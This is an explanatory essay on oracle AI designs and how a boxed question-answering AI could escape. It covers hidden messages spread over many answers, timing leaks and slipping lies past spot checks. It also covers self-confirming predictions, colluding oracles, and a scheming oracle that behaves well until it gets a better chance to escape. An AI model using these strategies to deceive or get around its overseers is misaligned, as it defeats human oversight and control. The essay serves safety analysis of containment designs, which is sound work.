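# How an oracle AI could escape its restricted channel: later occasions, reuse of the technology, and operators who widen access

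## What an oracle is, and what a restricted channel promises

An oracle AI is an artificial intelligence system that its designers have confined so that it can affect the world only by answering questions. It controls no machinery and has no internet connection, and people decide what to do with its answers. The idea comes from the literature on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. It responds to the worry that people might build such a system, and want to use it, before they know whether its goals are compatible with their own. The best-known analysis of the proposal is *Thinking inside the box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

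They contrast the oracle with two designs that act. A genie tries to fulfil its owner's wishes, and a sovereign acts on goals of its own. Bostrom reused the terms in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where a genie carries out one high-level command and then waits for the next, while a sovereign may pursue long-range objectives without waiting for anyone. According to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to the book, Bostrom thought that each type could more or less emulate the others, and that how they rank in safety was less obvious than it seems. An oracle can do a genie's work by writing a plan that people follow step by step. The three designs therefore differ in how much a person stands between the system and its effects, and need not differ in ability.

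### Why answering looked safer than acting

Even so, the oracle looks like the mildest of the three, and *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a shorter companion to the 2012 paper, gives two reasons for this view. The first is that a very capable system with access to a factory would have countless ways of escaping confinement, and a system that only returns text has none of those. The second is that a safe oracle is easier to specify. Anyone who wants a safe autonomous AI must give it values, and libertarians, communists and religious groups would each choose different ones, but they could all agree that a safe oracle stays confined and answers accurately. Describing that takes far fewer words than describing a complete set of human values, which by the paper's rough estimate makes a safe oracle many orders of magnitude easier to build than a safe general AI.

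The estimate depends on description length being a good measure of difficulty, and the paper itself advises against taking it too literally. A goal that is short to describe can still be hard to give to a system. "Stay in the box and answer accurately" fits on one line, yet nobody can reliably tell from examining a trained system whether it has that goal.

*Superintelligence 15* reproduces a passage in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, rejects the hope that a machine that only answers questions would need no goals, and so would have no reason to want freedom. He argues that a system giving superintelligent answers has to decide what to find out, how to reason and which response to return, and that this already requires it to steer towards something. People overlook the steering because their own happens in the background. Someone who replies "7:30" when asked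 the time does not feel any goal at work. His argument is strong against the kind of system he had in mind, one that plans its own learning and rewrites its own code, but weaker against a system that does no such planning. Bostrom thought an oracle could be either a tool without goals or a rational agent whose only available actions are answers, and worries about escape mostly concern the agent.

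### A design proposal in a world of agents

Most of the leading AI systems of 2026 are agents, systems that take actions towards a goal, rather than oracles. Developers build them by giving a model tools such as memory, a computer interface and a web browser, so that it can pursue a user's goal with much less human oversight (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 widely used agents, and included only systems that could choose their own tools and had write access to a computer. They also point out that a chatbot often does harm through a user who acts on its output, for instance by deploying malicious code that the chatbot wrote, whereas an agent can hack a website directly. The product page for Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a model built for the hardest technical tasks, advertises engineering work that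 runs for days and a lead agent that can coordinate more than a thousand subordinate ones, which is much closer to what the older vocabulary calls a genie.

Researchers still propose designs similar to the oracle. The closest is Scientist AI, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes it as a non-agentic system that combines a world model with a question-answering component, and that explains observations and reports its uncertainty without planning or acting. It could be used for safety research and as a guardrail around agents built by others.

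The oracle is also worth studying because it is the most tightly restricted system that anyone could still use. If a system limited to one-word answers can get around its restriction, a system with a browser and a command line can generally use the same method. But an agent's developers can learn very little from a demonstration that some oracle is safe.

### The box, the channel and three kinds of control

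The *box* is the set of physical, software and procedural barriers that keep a system from affecting anything except through its permitted output. That output is the *channel*. The channel is *restricted* when somebody limits the size, form, timing or readership of what passes through it. The *operators* are the people and organisations that run the system and decide what access it has, and they can remove the barriers.

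Suppose a materials laboratory has an oracle that is allowed to answer only yes or no. It runs on a computer in a locked room, without a network connection. An engineer types a question, such as "Will this alloy crack at minus forty degrees?", and one of two lamps lights up. The engineer later tests the alloy, scores the answer, and resets the machine to the state it was in before the question. This sequence is one *episode*, a bounded use of the system after which its reward is settled and the operators reset it or shut it down.

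The locked room is a physical barrier. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* considers adding a metal cage that blocks radio signals, a ring of high explosives and a concrete bunker. Its more useful advice is to prefer simple precautions. A superintelligent system might hack an advanced electronic lock, but it cannot break down a wall without limbs. Engineers understand physical barriers better than any other kind of control. But these barriers cannot control what the person who reads the lamps does after leaving the room.

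A restricted channel limits how much information the oracle can send out. A system that can answer only "yes", "no" or "undetermined" needs considerably longer to persuade anyone of anything than one that writes essays. Loosening the restriction adds risk but sometimes also brings a benefit. If the operators let the oracle report a probability to three significant figures, they give it more room for a hidden message, but they also need fewer follow-up questions. Resetting the oracle also limits information, because a system that remembers nothing of earlier sessions cannot pursue certain long-term plans. Restricting the information that goes in helps less, because a superintelligent oracle could infer a great deal from any question. The laboratory could not know how much it had revealed by asking, for example, about alloys in the cold.

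Controlling the system's motives, by contrast, aims at an oracle that would not misuse a wider channel if it had one, so a complete solution would leave little need for the box. According to the companion paper, this approach has the most room for progress but also presents a dilemma. Reinforcement learning, in which the system adjusts itself to earn reward, is a comparatively easy way to shape behaviour, but the resulting motives are hard to inspect. An explicitly written goal is easier to verify but much harder to write.

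Besides using these controls to prevent harm, operators can try to detect it. They might check a random sample of answers, chosen only after the oracle has answered so that it cannot behave well on just the test questions. Checking a thousand answers would give them a good estimate of the oracle's accuracy on questions of that sort. But accuracy does not guarantee safety, because an oracle can steer people with true answers as well as false ones.

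### The basic escape model

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, supposed that the barriers work perfectly and asked what could still go wrong. Their answer takes the form of a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of choice in terms of states, actions and rewards, and theirs is about as small as such a thing can be. In the starting state, a human has just asked a question. The oracle then picks one output from a list:

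$$o \in \{o_1, o_2, \dots, o_n, e\}$$

Each ordinary output $o_i$ leads to an end state, where the matter rests. The output $e$ eventually leads to the oracle's release. Release earns the highest possible reward, and every other outcome earns strictly less:

$$R(e) > R(o_i) \quad \text{for every } i$$

An oracle that maximises its reward and can work out which output is $e$ therefore picks $e$, whatever question the human asked.

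The word "eventually" leaves open what happens between the output and the release. The output might be a bribe, a threat, a show of benevolence that wins the operators over, or a sound answer to a technical question that influences events until somebody gives the oracle more control. In informal role-playing experiments, people playing the oracle have persuaded their guards to let them out. *Escape* therefore means any outcome in which the system, a copy of it or a successor that serves its goals acts outside the restrictions, whether it forced its way out or somebody let it out.

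Armstrong and O'Rourke's model makes two pessimistic assumptions: the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, so it will find an output that gets it released if one exists, and it values release above everything else. These assumptions are not forecasts. Nobody knows how powerful AI systems will become, how easily a machine could manipulate people through its answers, or what precautions those people would take, so any estimate of the danger would be a guess. A design that holds against the worst opponent also holds against weaker ones, so it does not depend on such a guess.

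This is a sound way to test designs, provided that nobody reads it as evidence about real systems. The conclusion needs both assumptions, because an oracle that strongly wants to be free may not be capable enough to find $e$, and a highly capable one that is indifferent to release has no reason to choose it. The model also shows where a designer could intervene. The designer can remove $e$ from the list, as in the Low-bandwidth Oracle, which may only choose from a short list of answers judged safe. The designer can also remove the reward for $e$, as in the Counterfactual Oracle, which earns reward only in the rare episodes in which nobody reads its answer.

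However, the model makes pessimistic assumptions about the machine but not about its operators. It includes them only as part of the mechanism by which $e$ leads to release. It has no state for a laboratory that buys a second machine, or for a manager who changes the rules for reasons unrelated to anything the oracle did.

### One safe answer and a system that stays in

For the oracle in the materials laboratory, the list of outputs shrinks to two:

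$$o \in \{\text{yes}, \text{no}\}$$

Armstrong and O'Rourke treat this as the extreme version of a restricted channel. They think a "yes" or "no" is highly unlikely to get the oracle released if the operators ask only a single question. That seems right for most questions, since a lone "yes" can't contain a plea or a blueprint. But if the engineer asks whether to connect the machine to the internet and intends to follow the advice, a "yes" releases it. Whether an answer is safe depends on the question and on what people intend to do with the reply, so the laboratory has to vet its questions as well as its lamps.

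Suppose it does so and the engineer can truthfully say that this answer cannot free the system. That statement covers only one output, in one episode, on one machine, under the rules in force that day. It does not imply the much stronger claim that the system is never freed. That claim would be true only if no later episode, other copy or change of rules led to escape either.

Armstrong and O'Rourke were aware of part of the difference. They call it crucial that the reward be *episodic*, meaning that the oracle cares only about the reward for its next output, not about the state of the world after many questions. Otherwise it might give a series of answers that are individually harmless but dangerous in combination. This is a condition on the oracle's motives, and the lamps cannot enforce it because they limit only what the oracle can output.

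The laboratory's oracle could get out in at least three ways while the engineer's statement remained true of every answer it ever gave.

- **Repeated use.** Over several years the laboratory asks thousands of questions, and the yeses and noes, each one harmless, add up to a recipe that the engineers follow and that leads to the oracle's release.
- **A copy run elsewhere.** Another team obtains the oracle's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that anyone can copy like any other file, and runs them on a server with an internet connection and no lamps.
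- **An operator who wants fuller answers.** The director, impressed by a long run of correct replies and tired of playing twenty questions, allows the oracle to explain itself in prose.

Only the first of these depends on the combined content of the oracle's answers. The other team may never have read any of the answers, and it was enough for the director that they were correct.

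## How many harmless answers can add up to a harmful one

Each time people use an oracle, the total information it has sent out grows, and so does the chance that at least one answer has led to an escape. The laboratory can estimate both without knowing the oracle's goals. This section starts with the oracle design that depends most on keeping answers small.

### The Low-bandwidth Oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke give the Low-bandwidth Oracle a fixed list of allowed answers:

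$$L = \{l_1, l_2, \dots, l_m\}$$

The designers keep the escape output $e$ off the list $L$. The oracle may prefer $e$ to everything else, but it can only pick from $L$. For some questions the designers can write the list by hand, such as the names of companies on a stock exchange. For more general questions they can estimate $K$, the length of the shortest message that could do harm, and allow only shorter messages. Length is measured in bits. One bit is the information in a single yes-or-no choice, so a list of all five-bit messages has $2^5 = 32$ entries.

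The list settles what the oracle can answer, and the reward settles what it is answering. Suppose the operators want to know which company's shares will do best over the next week. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest this reward for naming company $o$:

$$R(o) = \frac{|L| - r(o)}{|L| - 1}$$

Here $|L|$ is the number of companies and $r(o)$ is the rank of the named company at the end of the week. With ten companies, naming the best performer gives a reward of 1, naming the fourth best gives about 0.67, and naming the worst gives 0. The operators read the answer and may act on it. When the week is over, they give the oracle its reward and end the episode.

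The operators do not have to explain the reward to the oracle, because a sufficiently capable one could work out what they want. Some answers can also be judged only by comparison. In *Contest*, a 2019 post that offered prizes for good questions to ask an oracle, Armstrong imagined asking which AI safety team to fund. The operators would fund the oracle's choice and another team picked at random, then reward the oracle if they judged after a year that its choice had done better.

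### Why a safe list does not make safe pairs

By vetting $L$, the operators learn whether each message is harmless when read on its own. Two answers read together form a pair from $L \times L$, the set of all possible pairs, and nobody has vetted those pairs.

Armstrong and O'Rourke give an example. The operators trust any message of up to five bits, but their question has $1{,}024 = 2^{10}$ possible answers, so the answer takes ten bits. They are tempted to build two oracles and ask one for the first five bits and the other for the last five. Each message is within the limit. But together the two can form any of the $32 \times 32 = 1{,}024$ ten-bit messages, and the operators had no reason to trust a message that long.

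If one of those messages would get both oracles released, each oracle needs to supply only half of it, and both then receive more reward than a correct answer would have brought them. Inspecting the halves separately may reveal nothing. Cryptographers can split a message into two strings that each look random and reveal the message only when combined.

Armstrong and O'Rourke propose settling one answer completely before asking for the next. The operators run the first oracle, verify that its five bits are half of the correct answer, reward it and shut it down before starting the second. If the first oracle sent half of a dangerous message instead, it would normally fail the check and lose its reward, and its episode would end before the other half existed. This remedy assumes that an oracle cares only about the reward for its own answer.

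It also limits what the operators can ask. Suppose the laboratory's 1,024 candidate materials are all the combinations of 32 alloys and 32 heat treatments. If one alloy is the toughest whatever the treatment, the engineers can test the first oracle's choice of alloy by itself and then ask about treatments. If toughness depends on the combination, they cannot check the five bits that identify the alloy until they have the five that identify the treatment, so they should not split the question. Checking can also be slow. The question about funding takes a year to settle. Under Armstrong's contest rules, an oracle could run only once per episode, and anyone who wanted to use several oracles on one problem was asked to justify it.

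The remedy protects against oracles that collude, but not against a correct answer that happens to be dangerous. If the engineers assemble a recipe from steps that have each passed a test, they can tell from the tests that the recipe works, but they can't tell whether anyone should follow it.

### Counting the bits

$n$ answers of $b$ bits each can carry up to $nb$ bits, enough to distinguish $2^{nb}$ different messages. A thousand yes-or-no answers can carry 1,000 bits, or 125 characters of ordinary computer text, and ten thousand can carry about 200 words. A yes-or-no limit slows the channel, but people who keep asking can get any amount of text through it.

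Although the oracle does not choose the questions, someone who wants a complicated answer from a yes-or-no oracle has good reason to ask for it one bit at a time. An engineer who needs a complete design can ask whether the first binary digit of its description is a 1, then ask about the second digit, and continue until the oracle has written the whole document.

The oracle may also be able to send more than the one bit per answer that two lamps allow. If it can answer "undetermined" as well as yes or no, each answer carries up to $\log_2 3 \approx 1.6$ bits. It can also send information through the timing of its answers. If it can light either lamp during any one of sixty seconds, and somebody notices which second, it has 120 distinguishable signals. Each answer can then carry $\log_2 120 \approx 6.9$ bits, nearly seven times what the engineers thought they had allowed. They can prevent the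 leak through timing by holding every answer until a fixed time.

Adding up the limits on single answers can underestimate what the answers reveal together. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) proves a bound for filters that limit how much each answer from a language model reveals about something its developers want to withhold. Together, $k$ answers reveal at most $k$ times the limit for one answer, plus a term for the dependence between answers. With the two strings of coin tosses, the dependence term accounts for the whole leak. The paper compares the problem to one in privacy research, where removing names from a dataset failed to protect people because a combination of ordinary attributes could still identify them.

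### How much of the channel an oracle can use

The figure of $nb$ bits is a maximum, and an honest oracle could use little of it. If the alloy cracks in the cold, "yes" is the only correct answer, so the oracle has nothing to choose. It can insert a message of its own only by lying or by choosing among answers that would all satisfy the operators.

Häggström (2018), in *Strategies for an unfriendly oracle AI with reset button*, examined a very strict version of the design, proposed by the philosopher Toby Ord, in which the oracle answers only yes or no and the operators reset it after every answer. Häggström concluded that the oracle might in principle still smuggle out a dangerous message. Whether it could do so in practice was unclear, and depended on how well it could hide that its answers were dishonest.

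Concealment matters because spot checks would probably catch an oracle that sent a message through false answers. A message unrelated to the questions will match the true answers about half the time by chance, so an oracle that sends 100 bits, one per answer, has to give about 50 false answers. If the engineers check a random tenth of the answers, the probability that they miss all 50 lies is only $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. A cleverer code would need fewer lies, but more answers and a reader who knew how to decode them. Spot checks help with questions about alloys, which engineers can test, but not with questions that nobody can check, which are the ones an oracle would choose to lie about.

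The oracle can also influence people without sending them any text. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom pointed out in their 2012 paper that even repeated answers of "undetermined" can steer people. The operators choose each question based on the previous answers. If an engineer gets "undetermined" on four lines of research and clear answers on a fifth, the fifth will probably get the laboratory's time and money. Twenty yes-or-no answers can select one of more than a million possible sequences of questions. The oracle's influence is limited because it can steer the engineers only toward possibilities that their own questions raise. But a false "undetermined" is very hard to detect, because the engineers would have to find the answer themselves and then show that the oracle could have found it too.

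### Adding up the risk

The other sum concerns answers that are dangerous on their own. The designers may have missed a harmful entry on the list, or a question may turn out to be riskier than it looked. Suppose that each use has a probability $p$ of leading to an escape, and that the uses are independent, meaning that the outcome of one makes no difference to the chances of another. The probability that all $n$ uses go well is $(1-p)^n$, so the probability of at least one escape is:

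$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If $p$ is 0.1%, a thousand uses bring the total to about 63%. To keep the total under 1% over a thousand uses, the operators need a $p$ of about 0.001%.

| Risk per use | 100 uses | 1,000 uses | 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

Showing that $p$ is this small takes far more testing than most laboratories could do. After a thousand tests without an incident, the engineers can say with 95% confidence only that $p$ is below about 0.3%. If $p$ were 0.3%, the chance of an escape in another thousand uses would be 95%. The engineers would need about 300,000 tests without an incident to rule out a $p$ above 0.001% with the same confidence.

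Nobody has measured $p$ for an oracle that wants to escape, but researchers have measured how a similar risk grows when language models are sampled repeatedly. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to five small models trained to refuse them, without using tricks to get around the training. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests when they took only its most likely output, and at least one harmful response to 74.0% when they sampled 10,000 outputs per request. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. We can't infer much about a superintelligent oracle from rates for small models, but the experiment shows that a model whose most likely answer is harmless may still give a harmful one if asked thousands of times.

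If each of $n$ queries has probability $p$ of producing a harmful output, $np$ is the expected number of harmful outputs. It approximates the probability of at least one only when $np$ is small. Angell and colleagues use this approximation for a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. In that case $np$ is 1, but the probability of at least one harmful output is 63%.

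A single value of $p$ is a simplification as well. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewordings of a query could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, had already given each query its own probability $p_i$:

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i)$$

For a given average, unequal risks make the total risk higher. Suppose 999 of the laboratory's questions each carry a one-in-a-million risk and one carries a risk of 50%. The average is about 0.05%, which gives a total of 39% in the simpler formula, but the true total is 50%. If the engineers test a random hundred of the thousand questions, they will miss the risky one nine times out of ten. Jones and colleagues found that the total can also be high when no single query is especially risky.

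Jones and colleagues also found the growth regular enough to forecast. They estimated the probability for each query in a small test set, fitted a line to the ten highest, and extended it to larger numbers. When they used 900 samples to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Operators could try something similar with an oracle, provided they can recognise a dangerous answer. But the method assumes that later queries will resemble the ones tested, and a laboratory whose oracle keeps being right will probably start to ask it harder questions.

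### What the independence assumption hides

The 63% figure also assumes that the uses are independent. With a risk of 0.1% per use over a thousand uses, the true total could be anywhere from 0.1% to 100%. It is 0.1% if either every use causes an escape or none does, as when engineers ask a machine the same question a thousand times and it always gives the same answer. If exactly one of a thousand different questions is certain to cause an escape and nobody knows which, each question has a risk of 0.1%, but asking them all raises the total to 100%.

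*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) gives an intermediate case with a measured correlation. Two steps in a process each fail 5% of the time. If they were independent, at least one would fail 9.75% of the time and both would fail 0.25% of the time. With the measured correlation, the chance of at least one failure falls to about 8.3%, while the chance that both fail rises to about 1.7%, nearly seven times as high as under independence.

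Correlation between answers lowers the total risk if one bad answer is enough to cause harm, but raises it if the harm requires two bad halves. Suppose that each oracle in the ten-bit example has a 0.1% chance of sending its half of a dangerous message. The complete message arrives one time in a million if the oracles are independent, but could arrive one time in a thousand if they are copies that reason in the same way. A reader commenting on *Oracle paper*, Armstrong's post announcing the work, suggested that an oracle could also treat its own harmful output as evidence that similar oracles had already produced one.

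Using oracles from different developers may give operators less independence than they hope for, judging by evidence from programming. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites work by Nogueira and colleagues, who compared programs that twelve models wrote for 224 problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A majority vote among five of them improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have with independent failures.

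Layers of safeguards have the same weakness. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* describes ten hypothetical safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together once in ten cases. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) warns that a calculation that assumes independence produces a reassuring number, with no sign that the assumption is false.

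The formula counts only answers that are dangerous alone, so it misses the risk in the ten-bit example however well $p$ is estimated. Every five-bit answer there is safe by itself, so $p$ is zero, and the formula gives a total risk of zero no matter how many answers the operators combine. The laboratory therefore has to count bits as well.

### Answers that make themselves true

People read a Low-bandwidth Oracle's answer before they determine its reward, so the answer can change the outcome that the reward depends on. If the oracle names a company, investors may buy that company's shares and push up the price. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes describe the general concern that an oracle's answers can still manipulate the world. Armstrong accepts in *Contest* that the Low-bandwidth Oracle makes self-confirming predictions, and relies on the short list of allowed answers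 to limit the damage.

The best questions for this design have answers that do not depend on whether anyone hears them. An alloy cracks at minus forty degrees or it does not, whichever lamp lights up. Armstrong and O'Rourke also allow questions that are *top answer preserving*. They add a blank answer $\emptyset$ to the list, which stands for the oracle staying silent, and require that:

$$\arg\max_{o' \in L} \mathbb{E}(R(o') \mid o = \emptyset) = \arg\max_{o' \in L} \mathbb{E}(R(o'))$$

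The left-hand side is the answer that would be best if the oracle said nothing, and the right-hand side is the answer that is best once people hear it. The oracle's answer may affect the world, as long as it does not change which answer is best.

Suppose that, if the oracle stays silent, company A's shares will rise by 5%, company B's by 3% and all the others by less than 1%. If being named adds one percentage point to a company's rise, the question is top answer preserving, because naming B would lift it only to 4% and A would still be the right answer. If being named adds four points, whichever of the two the oracle names will come first, A with 9% or B with 7%. Either answer earns the full reward, so the oracle can decide which company's shares rise most.

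If predicting that a company will perform best makes it perform best, the oracle can choose which company to name without lying, and no accuracy check will catch it. If this worked for any of ten companies, each question would give the oracle about 3.3 bits to use as it liked. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider such questions the worst to ask, because the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely by predicting it.

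A short list of options does not remove the problem if one of them is dangerous. A commenter on *Contest* imagined operators who ask an oracle to choose between courses of action when a hostile AI is about to emerge. If one course would stop the hostile AI and another would let it take over and give the oracle its maximum reward, the oracle would recommend the second. The operators might have checked the wording of both options and found nothing wrong with either.

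### Nobody knows K

The most serious objection to the design is that it depends on $K$, the length of the shortest harmful message, which nobody knows. Armstrong and O'Rourke give no method for measuring it, and they acknowledge that this uncertainty may force operators to use a much shorter list than they would like.

$K$ may not have a single value. *An AI-in-a-box success model*, a proposal for running a boxed system, points out that the more the system knows about a particular operator, the more closely it can tailor a persuasive message to them, while messages that persuade people in general are likely to be longer. $K$ also depends on the question, and is only one bit if an engineer asks whether to connect the machine to the internet and intends to do whatever it answers.

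*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2021) proposes gathering evidence from chess games in which a player takes advice from a much stronger program without knowing whether it is designed to help the player win or lose. Researchers could let the program suggest one move, several moves, or moves with reasons, and measure how much a hostile adviser benefits from longer messages. They could also find out how likely the adviser must be to be friendly before the player should listen to it. A threshold of 40% would be more worrying than one of 20%.

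Chess already gives some reason to doubt that a five-bit message is safe. A typical position has thirty or forty legal moves, so naming one takes about five bits, and a single bad move can lose the game. But the experiment would measure how long a message must be to ruin a chess game, which may have little to do with how long it must be to persuade a director to open the box.

The objection shows that $K$ can't be treated as a known safety limit. It is weaker when the list is short enough for people to read every entry and think through what would happen if they acted on it. They can do that for 32 entries, and with some effort for 1,024 pairs. A third five-bit answer raises the number of combinations to 32,768, and a fourth to more than a million.

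Operators who are unsure of $K$ are also unsure how many questions they can safely ask. Unless they can check and settle each answer before asking the next question, the total of $nb$ bits must stay below $K$. If the longest message they can trust is five bits, they can ask five yes-or-no questions and must then stop permanently. If the limit is 1,000 bits, they can ask four such questions every working day for about a year.

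## Why an oracle might behave now and escape later

An oracle may give only good answers because that is its best route to release, and limits on its answers do not prevent this. The laboratory's yes-or-no oracle could correctly answer ten thousand questions about alloys, then say yes when a new director asks whether to connect it to the network. Safety researchers call this kind of strategy *scheming*.

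### When waiting pays

Suppose the oracle could try to escape today with a probability $s$ of success, and the engineers would scrap it if it failed. If it answers properly instead, it earns a reward $r$ and has a probability $q$ of escaping successfully later. Let $V$ be the value it places on release. It does better by behaving today when:

$$r + qV > sV$$

If $r$ is 1, $V$ is 50, $s$ is 1% and $q$ is 20%, good behaviour is worth 11 to the oracle and an escape attempt is worth 0.5, so it behaves. An oracle with no interest in release also behaves, because a correct answer earns 1 and an attempt earns nothing. The engineers get the same answers from both. They would see a difference only if a question raised $s$ to, say, 90%.

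To behave now and escape later, an oracle needs a *beyond-episode goal*, a goal about what happens after the current episode ends. Without one, it would gain nothing by waiting. It must also understand its situation well enough to recognise that its current opportunity to escape is poor and that good behaviour may bring a better one. Finally, something that serves its goal must exist when that opportunity comes. This could be a later run of the same machine, a copy, or a successor the laboratory trains to replace it. It could even be an unrelated AI, if the oracle expects that AI to reward it for helping.

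### Resetting and episodic reward

An oracle that is reset after each question can still wait for a chance to escape. The reset stops it from building up a plan from one answer to the next, but every run has the same weights and would apply the same rule, such as "answer correctly unless this answer would get me connected". The oracle needs no memory to follow this rule because it can recognise the chance from the question itself.

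Resetting gives each run a separate existence, so a run that cares only about its own fate gains nothing from a later run's escape. But as Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom noted in 2012, a system may value others like itself, which would give each run a reason to make escape easier for the next. Armstrong and O'Rourke observe that one oracle with a reward spread over many questions resembles many oracles with one question each. Conversely, a thousand runs that all want the same future can act much like one oracle that was never reset.

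Episodic reward addresses the goal directly. If the oracle cares only about the reward for its current answer, $V$ is zero for any release after the episode, and the oracle gains nothing by waiting. This protection is weaker when episodes are long. The question about which safety team to fund takes a year to settle, but people read the answer on the first day. If a misleading answer frees the oracle in March and the operators would have scored it in December, the oracle can benefit from release within the episode, so it has a reason to try even if it has no interest in the following year.

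A designer therefore has to make sure that nothing people do after reading an answer can affect the reward for it.

### The Counterfactual Oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke do this with a random device that determines, after the oracle writes its answer, whether anyone will see it. Usually the device allows the answer through, and the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero before reading it. Perhaps one time in a hundred, an *erasure event* occurs and nobody ever reads the answer. Instead, an automatic system waits for the real outcome, compares it with the hidden answer and rewards the oracle accordingly.

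Suppose the question is about some quantity $F$, such as a company's profit next year, and the oracle answers $o$. Its reward is:

$$R = I_E \cdot S(F, o)$$

$I_E$ is 1 if the erasure event $E$ occurs and 0 if it does not. $S$ is a *proper scoring rule*, a way of marking predictions under which a forecaster expects the best mark by stating the true average of $F$. The negative squared error, $-(F-o)^2$, is a common one. Since the oracle earns nothing without an erasure, its expected reward is:

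$$\mathbb{E}(R) = P(E) \cdot \mathbb{E}(S(F,o) \mid E)$$

The oracle cannot change $P(E)$, so it maximises the other factor. With the squared error, that factor is:

$$-\operatorname{Var}(F \mid E) - \big(o - \mathbb{E}(F \mid E)\big)^2$$

Nobody reads $o$ when $E$ occurs, so neither the variance nor the average of $F$ given $E$ depends on it. The oracle can only shrink the second term, and it does so completely by answering:

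$$o = \mathbb{E}(F \mid E)$$

This is the value that $F$ would have on average if nobody saw the prediction. The oracle no longer gains by giving an answer that persuades people to release it, because it is rewarded only when nobody reads the answer. The best answer does not depend on $P(E)$, so erasures can be rare.

The derivation holds only if the oracle cannot influence the random device or the automatic scorer. If that condition is met, the answers can be as long as the operators like, which is a large advantage over a list of five-bit messages. The operators can put many questions under one erasure event and add up the scores. They can also ask for the most likely outcome and its probability. Suppose an alloy will fail by cracking with a probability of 60% and by bending with a probability of 30%. Armstrong and O'Rourke give a family of scoring rules for such questions. Under a simple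 rule from that family, an honest "cracking, 60%" has an expected score of $0.6^2 = 0.36$, while an honest "bending, 30%" has an expected score of only 0.09.

The operators must be able to score an answer they haven't seen. If they ask whether a medical treatment works, they must test the treatment whenever the answer is erased. Otherwise the scorer has nothing to compare the answer with, and the oracle has no reason to make its visible answers good.

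### The 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on 26 fictional companies. If nobody sees the oracle's prediction, the companies earn profits of 25, 24 and so on down to 0. If people do see it, investors and customers respond, and the company earns 70% of what it would have earned plus 60% of what the oracle predicted.

Take the company that would earn 6 if left alone. The Counterfactual Oracle predicts 6, people read the prediction, and the profit becomes:

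$$0.7 \times 6 + 0.6 \times 6 = 7.8$$

The prediction is wrong by 1.8, and the reward is working as intended. An oracle that earned its reward for accuracy in the world where people read the answer would look for a prediction $p$ that makes itself true:

$$p = 4.2 + 0.6p, \quad \text{so} \quad p = 10.5$$

An accuracy check would pass a prediction of 10.5 and fail a prediction of 6, even though the oracle that predicts 10.5 has raised the company's profit by 75% to make its prediction correct.

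The oracle in the experiment was a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units, which learned only from the erased episodes. Its error fell to zero only on the predictions that people didn't read. For a perfectly trained network, the mean squared error on predictions people read would be about 19 if all the companies came up equally often, or a typical miss of a little over 4. Such a network makes no plans and has nowhere to escape to, so the experiment confirms the calculated effect of the reward but doesn't test whether a capable system would respond the same way.

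### Asking somebody else after an erasure

Armstrong and O'Rourke warn operators against asking a second oracle after the first one's answer is erased, though that is the obvious way to get the answer they still lack. If the first oracle anticipates this, its own answer going unread no longer means that no oracle's answer is read.

In the example of the company that earns 6, suppose the second oracle predicts 6 and the operators publish that. The profit is then 7.8. The automatic system will compare the first oracle's hidden answer with this outcome, so the first oracle does best by predicting 7.8. If people had read that answer instead, the profit would have been 8.88. With a third oracle behind the second, and a fourth behind that, the best predictions continue through 8.88 and 9.53 towards 10.5, the self-confirming value that the design was meant to avoid.

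Nobody has to break a rule for this to happen. Rubi and Johannes imagine OpenAI and DeepMind each asking a Counterfactual Oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts as though its own answer were hidden, but it knows that people will read the other one's. If investors react as they do in the experiment, and the erasures are rare and independent, the two best predictions $a$ and $b$ very nearly satisfy:

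$$a = 4.2 + 0.6b, \qquad b = 4.2 + 0.6a$$

The only solution is 10.5 for both. Two oracles of the safe kind have arrived at the answer of the unsafe kind.

Rubi and Johannes think operators would also tend to ask one oracle the same question repeatedly in different words, so a visible answer to one version would reveal the hidden answer to another. Erasing all the related answers together would stop both leaks, but the operators would have to recognise every related question, and rival companies would have to share one lottery. A more thorough remedy is to have the oracle predict a world in which no oracle can exist, but nobody knows how to train for that because the scorer can never observe such a world.

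### A hostile AI in the unread world

The Counterfactual Oracle predicts a world in which its answer stayed hidden, so the answer depends on who controls that world. A reader who entered *Contest* proposed asking the oracle for the most useful message that the operators would write to their past selves a week later if the oracle stayed silent. The message could contain scientific papers or the locations of coming disasters. The same reader pointed out that if a hostile AI took over during that week, it would write the message, the oracle would predict it accurately, and the operators would read it in a world where no such AI yet existed.

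The oracle in this story is accurately predicting what a malicious author would write, and does not itself want to escape.

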